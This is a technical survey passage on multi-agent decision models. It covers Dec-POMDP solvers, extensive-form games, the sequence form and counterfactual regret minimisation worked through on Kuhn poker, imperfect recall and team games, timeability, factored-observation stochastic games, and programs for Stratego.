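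Recent exact methods choose a joint decision rule in steps. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) lets the planner pick one agent's rule at a time, much as serialising splits a joint action into successive moves, and proves that this preserves the optimum. Given a linear estimate of the value of later choices, the planner can pick the best action for each of an agent's histories separately. After three rounds with two actions and two observations, that takes 16 comparisons per agent instead of a search through 65,536 joint rules. The problem is still NEXP-hard in the worst case, so the total computation can remain large, for instance because the planner needs many linear estimates.

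*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) describes a planner that also chooses one agent's action at a time, for teams in which each agent knows everything that the agents below it know. If robot 2 sees both signals and robot 1 sees only its own, the planner can choose robot 1's action and then let robot 2 pick the best reply to it. The paper proves that the planner can replace the full data with smaller, nested occupancy states without losing optimality.

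Approximate solvers can handle much larger teams if each agent interacts with only a few others. Oliehoek and colleagues tested this on a problem in which firefighters protect a row of houses. Each firefighter can fight the fire at one of two adjacent houses and sees only whether there are flames at that house. Fires spread between neighbouring houses, and the reward is a sum of one term per house. In the last round, each term depends on the actions of at most two firefighters, so a solver can handle many small problems instead of one large one. In earlier rounds every firefighter may affect every house, but most of the computation goes into the last round because the histories are longest there. Splitting up the last round made the solver about a hundred times faster in a preliminary test.

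Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2011) extended the idea to 1,000 firefighters in *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games*. Earlier Dec-POMDP methods had not gone beyond 20 agents. Their fastest solver, max-plus, passes messages between the small problems until the agents' choices are consistent. It may not find the optimum when the links between agents form loops.

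## Extensive-form games

The hardness results in the last two sections measure running time relative to the length of a short list of rules. An extensive-form game instead includes every possible course of play, so its description is often exponentially longer than the rules. But if there are two players with opposed rewards and neither forgets anything, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of that description.

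### The tree and its information sets

Harold Kuhn gave the model its present form in 1953. An extensive-form game is a tuple

$$(N, H, P, f_c, \{\mathcal{I}_i\}_{i \in N}, \{u_i\}_{i \in N}),$$

where $H$ is a finite set of histories. A history is the sequence of all moves so far, and each history is a node of a tree whose root is the empty sequence. At every node where play continues, $P$ names the player who moves, or chance. At a chance node, $f_c$ gives the probability of each move. At a terminal history $z$ the game is over and player $i$ receives the payoff $u_i(z)$, which can include rewards collected on the way. Finally, $\mathcal{I}_i$ divides player $i$'s nodes into information sets, groups of nodes that the player cannot tell apart. All nodes in a set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the available actions would tell the player which node it had reached.

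Only one player moves at each node, so simultaneous choices must be written as a sequence of moves. In the door game, the guard picks a door at the root, and the intruder's two nodes form a single information set because the intruder cannot see the guard's choice. If the intruder could see it, the tree would have the same nodes and payoffs, but each of the intruder's nodes would be its own information set.

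A behavioural strategy $\pi_i(a \mid I)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ at each information set $I$. A pure strategy picks one action at every information set, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A player with a mixed strategy randomises once, before play begins, while a player with a behavioural strategy randomises at each decision.

A player has perfect recall if all nodes in each of its information sets share the same sequence of its own earlier information sets and actions. Kuhn proved in 1953 that such a player can replace any mixed strategy with a behavioural one that gives each terminal history the same probability as the mixed strategy does, whatever the other players do. Among the pure strategies that make the player's own moves on the way to $I$, $\pi_i(a \mid I)$ is the share of total probability held by those that choose $a$ at $I$.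 Perfect recall ensures that this share is the same at every node of $I$.

A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single node, so that the player to move always knows everything that has happened. It has complete information if all players know the rules, including each other's payoffs. Chess has both, while poker has complete but imperfect information. The door game with a secret also has complete but imperfect information. A coin toss decides what the doors are worth, and in the tree this toss is a chance move that only the intruder sees. John Harsanyi showed in 1967 that games with incomplete information can in general be modeled this way if the players agree on the probabilities of the chance move.

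### Kuhn poker

Kuhn argued in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) that real poker is hard to analyze only because of the amount of computation, so he reduced the game to a manageable size. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and nobody sees the third. The first player checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player folds and loses its chip, or calls by adding one more. After a check, the second player checks or bets, and if it bets, the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

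There are six deals, each with probability 1/6, and five possible betting sequences: check-check, check-bet-fold, check-bet-call, bet-fold and bet-call. The tree therefore has 30 terminal histories. The other nodes are the chance node at the root and 24 decision nodes, four for each deal. A player knows its own card and the betting so far, but not which of the other two cards the opponent holds, so each information set contains two nodes. Each player has six information sets, one for each of the three cards in each of two betting situations, and therefore $2^6 = 64$ pure strategies.

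If the cards lay face up, the game would have perfect information. We could solve it in one pass from the end of the tree to the root, picking the mover's best action at each node. The player with the higher card would win one chip, and the game's value would be 0. With hidden cards, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, which *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes using a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3.

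| Card | First player bets at the start | First player calls after check-bet | Second player bets after a check | Second player calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | $\alpha$ | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | $1/3 + \alpha$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | $3\alpha$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first player bluffs with the jack a third as often as it bets the king. A second player who holds the queen and sees a bet therefore believes that the opponent has the king with probability 3/4. Calling earns $\tfrac14 \times 2 - \tfrac34 \times 2 = -1$ on average, the same as folding. The second player calls just often enough to make the first player indifferent between betting and checking the jack, since it loses 1 on average either way. The first player loses 1/3 on average with the queen and wins 7/6 with the king, so its average over the three cards is $(-1 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac76)/3 = -\tfrac1{18}$.

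The second player's belief depends on the first player's strategy, as the guard's did in the door game with a secret, so solving one part of the tree at a time cannot produce these probabilities. Backward induction needs a subgame, a part of the tree that begins at a node the mover can identify and that contains the whole of every information set it touches. Kuhn poker has no subgame smaller than the whole game.

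### The sequence form

The game can be solved from a payoff table with a row or column for each pure strategy, but the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. For Kuhn poker the table has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ entries. A behavioural strategy is much shorter, with one free probability at each of a player's six information sets, but the probability that the first player checks the king and then calls is a product of two unknowns. As Farina (2023) points out in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, expected payoff is therefore not a convex function of these probabilities, and linear programming does not apply directly.

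The sequence form, which von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, developed for computation, makes the products themselves the unknowns. It works as follows:

1. List each player's sequences, the lists of its own moves from the root to some point in the tree. With a given card, the first player can have the sequences "check", "bet", "check, fold" and "check, call". Three cards and the empty sequence make 13. The second player also has 13.
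2. Give each sequence $s$ a weight $x(s)$, the product of the player's own probabilities along it. The empty sequence has weight 1. If $s_I$ is the player's sequence on reaching information set $I$, the weights must satisfy
$$\sum_{a \in A(I)} x(s_I a) = x(s_I), \qquad x \ge 0.$$
With the king, for example, the weights of "check, fold" and "check, call" add up to the weight of "check".
3. Write the expected payoff as $\sum_{s,t} A(s,t)\,x(s)\,y(t)$, where $y$ contains the second player's weights and $A(s,t)$ is the first player's payoff when the sequences $s$ and $t$ end the game, multiplied by the probability of the chance moves. Only 30 of the $13 \times 13$ entries of $A$ differ from zero, one for each terminal history.
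4. For each information set $J$ of the second player, add an unknown $q_J$ for the part of the first player's expected payoff that comes from hands reaching $J$. The second player picks the action that makes this part smallest, so $q_J$ can be no larger than what any action at $J$ allows. Then choose $x$ and $q$ to maximise the sum of the $q_J$.

For a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet, step 4 gives two conditions, one for folding and one for calling:

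$$q_J \le \tfrac16\bigl[x(\text{J bet}) + x(\text{K bet})\bigr], \qquad q_J \le \tfrac16\bigl[-2x(\text{J bet}) + 2x(\text{K bet})\bigr].$$

In equilibrium, $x(\text{J bet}) = \alpha$ and $x(\text{K bet}) = 3\alpha$, and both right-hand sides equal $2\alpha/3$. The program has 19 unknowns (13 weights and six $q_J$), and its maximum is $-1/18$. If the second player could move again after some action, the right-hand side for that action would also include the $q$ of the later information sets. Dividing the weight of a sequence by the weight of the sequence it extends gives the behavioural probability of its last action.

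Step 2 relies on perfect recall because the equation for $I$ requires a single sequence $s_I$. If the player had forgotten one of its own moves, different nodes of $I$ would have different sequences.

The linear program is about as large as the tree, so solving it takes polynomial time. If the payoffs and chance probabilities are rational, then so are all its coefficients, the value and some pair of equilibrium strategies. The square roots that made exact solution hard in zero-sum Markov games therefore cannot appear. With OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the size of the payoffs.

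### Counterfactual regret minimisation

For large games, even a linear program the size of the tree is too big. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced a method that starts with arbitrary strategies and improves them a little at every information set in each iteration. (By the usual definitions, their games have imperfect information, not incomplete information.)

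A player's regret is the difference between what the best fixed strategy would have earned over all iterations and what the player actually earned, given the opponent's strategies. Counterfactual regret measures this at a single information set. For iteration $t$, let $w^t_{-i}(h)$ be the product of the chance and opponent probabilities on the path to node $h$, leaving out player $i$'s own. The counterfactual value of action $a$ at $I$ is

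$$v^t(I, a) = \sum_{h \in I} w^t_{-i}(h)\, u^t_i(ha),$$

where $u^t_i(ha)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff if it plays $a$ at $h$ and everybody then follows the current strategies. The algorithm keeps a running total for every action,

$$R^T(I, a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl[v^t(I, a) - \sum_{b} \pi^t_i(b \mid I)\, v^t(I, b)\Bigr],$$

and in iteration $T+1$ it plays each action with probability proportional to the positive part of its total. If no total is positive, it chooses uniformly.

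In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, both players play uniformly at random, so a first player who holds the jack loses $1/2$ on average by betting and $5/4$ by checking. In the second iteration, the first player always bets the jack. But the second player now always calls with the queen and king, so betting loses 2, while checking and then folding would lose only 1. After weighting by 1/3, the probability of holding a jack, the total regrets are 3/24 for betting and 5/24 for checking, so in the third iteration the first player bets the jack with probability 3/8.

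The strategies can keep swinging back and forth like this. Their averages are what converge. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of the players' sequence weights over all iterations. The payoff is linear in each player's weights, so the two players' average regrets add up to

$$\max_x x^\top A \bar y - \min_y \bar x^\top A y.$$

If each average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the averages. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, which gives the bound

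$$\text{average regret of player } i \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_i\, |\mathcal{I}_i| \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between player $i$'s highest and lowest payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ is the number of its information sets and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. For Kuhn poker this is $4 \times 6 \times \sqrt2/\sqrt T$, or about $34/\sqrt T$, so a guaranteed regret of 0.01 takes about 11.5 million iterations. Each further decimal digit takes a hundred times as many. Methods with a better guarantee, proportional to $1/T$, have existed for a long time, but variants of regret minimisation have usually been faster in practice.

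Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states and $3 \times 10^{14}$ information sets. They reduced it to about $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ states and 57 million information sets by sorting hands into ten groups by strength in each of the four betting rounds and treating hands in the same group as identical. The player remembered the groups from earlier rounds. Each iteration sampled one deal and updated only the information sets consistent with it, visiting 18,496 states. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors.

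An opponent who also had to treat similar cards as identical could then win at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the computed strategy. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. An opponent who distinguishes all cards may win more, but Zinkevich and colleagues could not compute how much.

The method stores one total for every action at every information set. At four bytes per total and up to three actions per information set, the full game needs up to 3.8 petabytes before compression. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how CFR+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero after every iteration, essentially solved the game in 2015 without grouping cards. It was the first imperfect-information game that people play competitively to be essentially solved.

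### Players who forget, and teams

Letting players forget information could save memory. If players in the hold'em experiment forgot the groups from earlier rounds, the last round could use 10,000 finer groups instead of the 10,000 combinations of old ones. The players would then have imperfect recall, so the proof of convergence would no longer apply. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) gives an example in which the algorithm's regret stays high because small regrets at every information set no longer imply a small overall regret.

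Imperfect recall also makes the problem itself harder. Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. The problem is harder still when both players have imperfect recall.

A simple game that encodes 3-SAT shows where the hardness comes from. Chance picks one of $m$ clauses uniformly at random, and the player sees it and names one of its three variables. The player then forgets the clause and, knowing only which variable it named, sets that variable to true or false. It wins 1 if this value satisfies the clause. The player's choices in the second step assign a value to every variable. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the player can always win. If not, every assignment fails at least one clause, so the player wins with probability at most $1 - 1/m$. The tree has only $6m$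 terminal histories, so the hardness does not come from the size of the tree.

Two teammates who cannot communicate could play the same game. One would see the condition and name a variable, and the other would see only the variable and set it. Neither forgets anything, but the team, treated as a single player, has imperfect recall. This is why team games are hard even relative to the size of the tree. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) studies such games, motivated by bridge, where partners cannot see each other's cards. If teammates always see each other's cards and moves, the team has perfect recall and can use the sequence form as one player.

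Forgetting can also leave a game with no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Suppose two intruders on one team each choose a door without seeing the other's choice. They win 1 if they choose the same door and the guard watches the other one, and 0 otherwise. If they independently go left with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the guard can hold them to the smaller of $xy$ and $(1-x)(1-y)$, which is never more than 1/4. If they could use a shared coin toss to decide whether both go left or both go right, they would win 1/2 on average. If one intruder instead makes both choices but forgets the first before making the second, the coin toss becomes a mixed strategy that no behavioural strategy can reproduce, so Kuhn's theorem fails. No equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists because the intruder can win at least 1/2 against any guard strategy by always choosing the door the guard watches less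 often, but the guard can hold any behavioural strategy to at most 1/4.

If teammates are modelled as separate players, it is an equilibrium for both to randomise evenly, since neither can improve the odds alone. *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information* explains that the strategies that guarantee a team the highest payoff without a shared signal are called a team max-min equilibrium.

When a player can pass through the same information set twice, even a lone player may need to randomise. In an example by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether the current one is the first. The driver's payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. A driver who always leaves gets 0 and one who never leaves gets 1, but a driver who continues with probability 2/3 at each exit gets 4/3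 on average. *Imperfect-Recall Games* mentions a similar situation in which developers test an AI agent in simulation, and the agent must later act in the real world without knowing how it acted in the test.

Forbidding randomisation can also make a game hard to solve. With perfect recall and no chance moves, the best pure strategy against a worst-case opponent can be found in time linear in the size of the tree. With chance moves, the problem is NP-hard even with perfect recall. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin in Extensive-Form Games* compares such cases for single players and for teams.

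### Payoffs that are not opposed

With general payoffs, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players and perfect recall, because any payoff table can be written as a tree with two moves in which the second player doesn't see the first player's move. For payoff tables, deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium with certain natural properties, such as a high total payoff, is NP-complete. The sequence form still helps with two players. Garrido-Merchán notes that the equilibrium conditions become a linear complementarity problem, a system of linear conditions in which certain pairs of unknowns may not both be positive. Lemke's algorithm solves it, but takes exponential time in the worst case.

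Correlation makes the problem easier, as it does for payoff tables, but in a tree the timing of the recommendations also matters. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a pure strategy for each player at the start but reveals each recommended action only when the player reaches the information set. A player who disobeys gets no more recommendations. Since players know less when they decide whether to obey, this allows outcomes that are impossible if they hear all their recommendations at the start.

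For example, suppose the first driver in the game of chicken can stay at home for a payoff of 5 before the race begins. Under the mediator's recommendations from the first section, racing gives an average payoff of 5.25, so a driver who has not yet received a recommendation races. A driver who has already been told to swerve expects only 14/3 from racing and stays at home.

Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel showed in 2008 that an extensive-form correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time for any number of players with perfect recall. Finding the best one, for instance the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard even with two players if the tree has chance moves. Von Stengel and Françoise Forges showed the same year that, for two players without chance moves, a linear program of polynomial size finds the best one.

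### When nobody can write out the tree

In Stratego, a board game, two players each place 40 pieces in secret and then take turns moving them, trying to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type becomes known only when it fights. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) puts the number of possible states at about $10^{535}$, compared with $10^{164}$ for Texas hold'em with free bet sizes. No computer can store a number for every information set of a game this large. The strongest poker programs avoid this by solving small parts of the game during play, but their method needs more computation the more hands an opponent could hold. Hold'em has 1,326 such hands, while Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ arrangements of pieces. DeepMind (2022) therefore used no tree search in its Stratego program, DeepNash, which lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met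 at the 2023 world championship.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. It learned from 163 million games against itself, about a thirtieth of DeepNash's 5.5 billion, and training cost less than $8,000.

Ataraxos uses parts of the tree formalism without building the tree. Its main neural network computes a behavioural strategy, giving a probability for each legal move from a description of what the player to move knows. The description covers the visible board, the last 32 moves and a long list of facts about the past, such as which pieces have moved or fled from a threat. Two different histories can produce the same description, so strictly speaking the program may have imperfect recall. A second network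 estimates the probability of each arrangement of the opponent's hidden pieces, which amounts to a belief over the nodes of the current information set.

Search uses both networks. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements, plays each candidate move out for up to 40 moves and averages the predicted results. It then adjusts its probabilities at the current information set only, as if these results had come from one more round of training. Against a reference opponent, search raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Replacing the learned beliefs with beliefs suited to an opponent who moves at random cut the rating to 2,148. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the network's own strategy, the rating fell to 1,733, well below the 2,095 achieved without search.

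The program stores no regrets and does not average its strategies. To stop the strategies from cycling, the training instead penalises moving too far from a simple random strategy and limits the size of each update. Both the penalty and the updates shrink as play improves. The convergence proof for counterfactual regret minimisation does not cover this procedure.

The match is therefore the main evidence of strength. Niemeijer had 20 games over three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and received $100 for each win. That makes an easily exploitable flaw unlikely. The match does not measure how much a perfect opponent could win, because nobody can compute a best response in a game of this size.

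Sokota and colleagues applied the same method to *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third, and beat the best earlier programs. They also applied it to Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With two players, the program averaged 24.65 points out of a possible 25 and got a perfect score in 78 per cent of games. Its average is therefore at most 0.35 points below the optimum, even though finding optimal team strategies is intractable in the worst case.

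## Translating one model into another

A program that plays Stratego contains the game's rules rather than its tree. The rules consist of a board position, a procedure that updates it after each move, and a description of what each player sees. They amount to a POSG, and playing them forward in every possible way produces the extensive-form tree. The two models therefore describe almost the same games, but some translations between them make the description enormously longer, and others discard information that solvers need.

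### Public and private observations

Kovařík and colleagues designed the factored-observation stochastic game (FOSG) to connect the two models. It is a tuple

$$(N, W, p, w^{\text{init}}, A, T, R, O),$$

where $W$ is the set of states, play starts in $w^{\text{init}}$, and $p(w)$ is the set of players who act in state $w$. The other players take a dummy action there. The joint actions $A$, transitions $T$ and rewards $R$ work as in a POSG, but without discounting, and play must eventually end. After every transition from $w$ to $w'$ under joint action $a$, player $i$ receives a private observation $O_{\text{priv}(i)}(w, a, w')$, and everybody receives the same public observation $O_{\text{pub}}(w, a, w')$. Each player can tell the two parts apart.

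These observations are deterministic, but the state can include the noise. For the two robots whose signals are 80 per cent accurate, the state can record the correct door and both signals, which gives eight states.

A POSG is a FOSG in which the public observation is always empty and all players act in every state after the first. Merging each player's public and private observations into one turns any FOSG into a POSG. The players have the same strategies in both games, and these lead to the same payoffs, so theorems about one model carry over to the other. The conversion loses only the label that marks part of each observation as public.

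The label matters because players reason about each other's knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a traveller knows that a friend would gladly come to the airport, and the friend knows that the traveller would like a lift. Unless they have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi. Common knowledge can be hard to work out, but public information is easy to recognise from the way players receive it, for instance as a card placed face up on the table. The rules of most games already specify which events are public.

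The two-round door game with a secret is a simple FOSG. The intruder privately observes which door is better. After each round, both players' choices become public, since the guard sees which door the intruder chose and the intruder can infer the guard's door from being caught or not.

### Unrolling the rules into a tree

Turning a FOSG into a tree is called unrolling, and it takes five steps:

1. Serialise the game, so that only one player acts at a time.
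2. Create a node for every history, meaning every sequence of states and actions that can occur from the start.
3. For each player, group the nodes at which that player has the same action-observation history. Do this for all players at every node, including those who are waiting for their turn.
4. Group the nodes that share the same sequence of public observations into public sets.
5. Give each terminal node the sum of the rewards on the way to it.

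The tree for the two-round door game has a coin toss at the root, 30 decision nodes and 32 terminal nodes if the intruder moves first in each round and chance nodes with a single outcome are left out. The guard has five information sets, one in round one and one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Each contains four nodes, because the guard knows neither which door is better nor where the intruder has just gone. Each of the intruder's ten decision nodes is its own information set.

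Kovařík and colleagues call the result an augmented extensive-form game. They prove that every FOSG unrolls into an augmented game with perfect recall and no thick public sets, and that every augmented game with these two properties comes from some FOSG. A set is thick if it contains both a node and one of that node's descendants, so a player could not tell whether a move had already happened. Unrolling never creates thick sets because every player at least observes that a step has passed. Perfect recall holds because step 3 groups nodes by everything the player has done and seen.

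The proof of the converse turns every node of the tree into a state and every information set into an observation, and gives all rewards at the end. This always works, but the resulting model is no more compact than the tree. The door game becomes a model with 63 states, although its original rules need little more than the two possible secrets and a count of the rounds.

### Trees that no clock allows

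Kuhn's classical definition has no public sets, and it gives a player information sets only where that player moves. If we delete the additional sets from an unrolled FOSG, the remaining classical tree has perfect recall and is timeable. Timeable means that we can assign a time to every node so that each move comes at least one unit after the move before it, and all nodes in an information set have the same time. In an unrolled FOSG, the number of steps so far can serve as the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, conversely, every classical tree with these two properties arises in this way, up to dummy moves. If a timeable tree has gaps longer than one unit between moves, dummy chance moves can fill them, and this at most squares the number of nodes.

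Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2015), in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*, give a small game that fails the condition. A coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she went first, and receives 1 if she is right. The tree places both of a player's nodes in one information set, so every strategy earns 1/2 on average. Player 1 moves first after heads and second after tails, so her information set would need a time both earlier and later than player 2's, which is impossible. If the organisers question the first player at one o'clock and the second at two, players who know the schedule and have a watch can always guess correctly.

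Asking both players at the same moment would hide the order in this game, but it does not work in a variant where the second player gets a question only if the first guessed correctly. Random times cannot hide the order perfectly either. Each player's question time would need the same distribution whether that player goes first or second, so player 1's average time would have to be both earlier and later than player 2's.

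But random times can hide the order almost completely. Suppose the organisers choose a whole number $i$ between 1 and 100 at random, then ask the first player at time $i$ and the second at time $i+1$. A player learns something only if her question comes at time 1 or time 101, so 98 per cent of the time neither player learns anything. Even with the best use of her watch, a player guesses the order correctly with probability only 0.505. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that a schedule of this kind can approximate every extensive-form game as closely as we like. For some games, though, the time required grows as a tower of exponentials, $2^{2^{\cdots}}$, whose height increases with the number of players, so nobody could play them on such a schedule.

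Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that a game tree without an exact timing cannot represent any real strategic situation, because nobody can enforce its information sets. This is convincing for people, who have a sense of time, but not for every program, since a program without access to a clock could play the coin game exactly as the tree describes. Programs can also be given imperfect recall. Jakobsen and colleagues mention that poker researchers sometimes erase a program's memory so that it can replay the same cards from the other side, which is not feasible with human players. Kovařík and colleagues accordingly limit their own claim to games against people.

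One can easily check whether a tree is timeable by shrinking each information set to a point and drawing an arrow from one point to another wherever a move leads from the first set to the second. The tree is timeable exactly when no path of arrows returns to its starting point. The coin game is not timeable because arrows run both ways between the two players' information sets.

### Histories that reach the same state

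When two histories of a Markov game reach the same state in the same round, the rest of the game is the same for both, but the unrolled tree contains a separate copy for each. Take a Markov game with 10 states, two players with three actions each, and 10 rounds, in which every joint action can lead to every state. A solver that works backwards from the last round needs one payoff table per state and round, or 100 tables with nine entries each. In the tree, each round multiplies the number of histories by $9 \times 10 = 90$, so a single starting state leads to $90^{10}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$, complete histories.

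In a Markov game, a solver can merge these copies if it has access to the states. When players have private information, merging is generally wrong because the value of a state can depend on their beliefs, as in the door game with a secret.

A game without a final round cannot become a finite tree. A finite tree can only approximate the repeated door game by cutting it off. With a cutoff of 22 rounds, the tree has about 12.6 million complete histories, whereas value iteration uses 22 small tables. Every such tree has a rational value, so the trees' values reach the irrational value of the endless game only in the limit.

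The restriction to stationary policies is also awkward to express in a tree, because players can normally choose different probabilities at every information set. To make a player act the same way whenever a state recurs, the tree would need an information set that contains a node and some of its descendants. The player would then have imperfect recall, and the algorithms from the previous section would not apply.

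The algorithms transfer well between the two forms. On a tree, counterfactual regret minimisation uses the total payoff at the end, while a reinforcement learning version would naturally use only the rewards still to come. Kovařík and colleagues prove that both versions compute the same strategies if players always know how much they have earned so far. Past rewards then add the same amount to the value of every available action, so they cancel out of the regrets.

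### What players know between their moves

Converting an augmented tree to a classical one loses information about players who are not moving. Kovařík and colleagues show two augmented games with different information sets and public sets that convert to the same classical tree. The door game can be extended to a similar pair.

Suppose a coin toss decides which door is better. The guard locks itself in behind a door without knowing the result. The intruder then chooses a door, knowing the result but not where the guard is. In one version, only the intruder ever learns the result. In the other, a loudspeaker announces it to both players once the guard has locked itself in.

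Both versions have the same classical tree. The guard has one information set with two nodes, and the intruder has two information sets with two nodes each. What the guard hears afterwards does not appear in the tree, because the guard never moves again. But when the intruder chooses, the loudspeaker version has two public sets of two nodes each, while the secret version has one public set containing all four nodes.

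The difference doesn't affect this small game, but it matters to programs that solve parts of a large game during play. Such a program must consider every position that some player still thinks possible, then every position that a player in one of those positions would think possible, and so on. This chain never leaves the current public set, so the program can ignore positions outside it. With the loudspeaker, the program can study two nodes at a time instead of four. In poker, it can likewise ignore every betting sequence except the one that happened.

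Reconstructing public information from a classical tree has given strange results. Kovařík and colleagues applied the best existing rule, by Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling, to a hand of limit hold'em in which both players make only the default bets. Someone who knows poker would expect 12 public states along this history, but the rule produces five, and these do not match the rounds of the game. A rule that suits all games is unlikely, since the tree does not show when a waiting player learned something. In Hanabi, players learn mostly from what others do, while in some exploration games they learn mostly from their own moves. Programmers have therefore often built the missing information into their solvers by hand, such as the fact that cards are private and bets are public, which makes the solvers harder to reuse for other games.

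### Polynomial in the tree, exponential in the rules

A linear program solves two-player zero-sum trees with perfect recall in polynomial time, but the competitive problem that Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied for POSGs is complete for NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$. Most of this difference comes from the input, which is the full tree in the first result and the POSG's description in the second. The 10-state Markov game above needs only 900 transition probabilities, but its tree has more than $10^{19}$ histories.

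The problems also differ, because Goldsmith and Mundhenk's result is about teams whose members cannot communicate, and the linear program does not apply to such teams even when the whole tree is available. The table separates the two effects for games that have no more rounds than there are symbols in their rules.

| Who plays | Measured against the tree | Measured against the rules |
|---|---|---|
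| One player with partial observations | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Two opposed players who may randomise | Polynomial time | Exponential time is enough |
| One team without communication | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Two opposed teams with deterministic policies | In NP with an NP oracle | Complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |

From the row for two opposed players onwards, each entry on the right is the exponential counterpart of the one on the left. The single-player problem is easier than this pattern predicts, because a solver never has to store the whole tree.

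The table also helps in assessing a disagreement over which model suits hidden information. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) write that Markov games with partial observations are challenging to solve, even when the agents cooperate. They say that extensive-form games "can handily model imperfect information" and have polynomial-time algorithms under mild conditions. Kovařík and colleagues instead treat the POSG as the underlying model and derive the tree from it.

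Zhang and colleagues compare different kinds of game and also measure difficulty against different input sizes. Their evidence that partially observed Markov games are hard comes largely from teams and measures difficulty against the size of the rules. Their evidence that trees are easy comes from games such as two-player poker and measures difficulty against the size of the tree. Rewriting a particular game in the other form does not make it easier. Two-player poker stated as a POSG unrolls into the same tree that the linear program solves, and a Dec-POMDP is still NP-hard after unrolling. Their remark does fairly describe where the methods came from, since game theorists developed both the sequence form and counterfactual regret minimisation on trees.

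Kovařík and colleagues' view fits problems that begin with rules, including nearly all games that people or programs play. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making (Extended Abstract)* summarises this view by classing POSGs and FOSGs as compact representations and trees as computation-friendly ones. The word "underlying" is too strong for a small tree that someone drew directly, such as a model of a negotiation with ten positions. Several FOSGs with different public information may fit that tree equally well, and none of them has to be shorter than the tree.

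### Games on public beliefs

Unrolling handles private information by listing every history. Another approach keeps the rules but redefines the state, using the same common information $c_t$, private information $p_t^i$ and prescriptions as the methods for delayed sharing. In the version for teams, which Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published in 2013, an imaginary coordinator sees only $c_t$ and gives each player a prescription, in which the player looks up the action for its own $p_t^i$.

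The coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the real state and everybody's private information. Its belief is

$$\Pi_t(s, p) = P(s_t = s,\; p_t = p \mid c_t).$$

Garrido-Merchán explains that, provided shared information stays shared, the coordinator can achieve exactly what the team can, and an optimal strategy for the coordinator gives an optimal joint policy. The team does not need a real coordinator, because all players know $c_t$ and each can compute the coordinator's prescriptions alone. Their results will match as long as they break ties in the same way. If the players share nothing, $\Pi_t$ is the occupancy state of a Dec-POMDP.

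The drawback is the number of prescriptions. A player with $|A_i|$ actions and $|P_i|$ possible pieces of private information has $|A_i|^{|P_i|}$ prescriptions. For the two robots with one signal each, that gives the 16 pairs of rules compared earlier. If robot 1 announces its signal, it has no private information left and the number of pairs falls to 8. In Garrido-Merchán's larger examples, the number of joint prescriptions for a single round is 6,561 for two agents with four possible observations and three actions each, and about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for three agents with eight observations and four actions each.

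There is probably no polynomial-time translation that turns every team problem into a finite-horizon POMDP. Finite-horizon POMDPs are solvable in polynomial space, while the team problem is NEXP-complete, so such a translation would imply that NEXP equals PSPACE, which few complexity theorists expect. The method is therefore most useful when players share most of what they observe.

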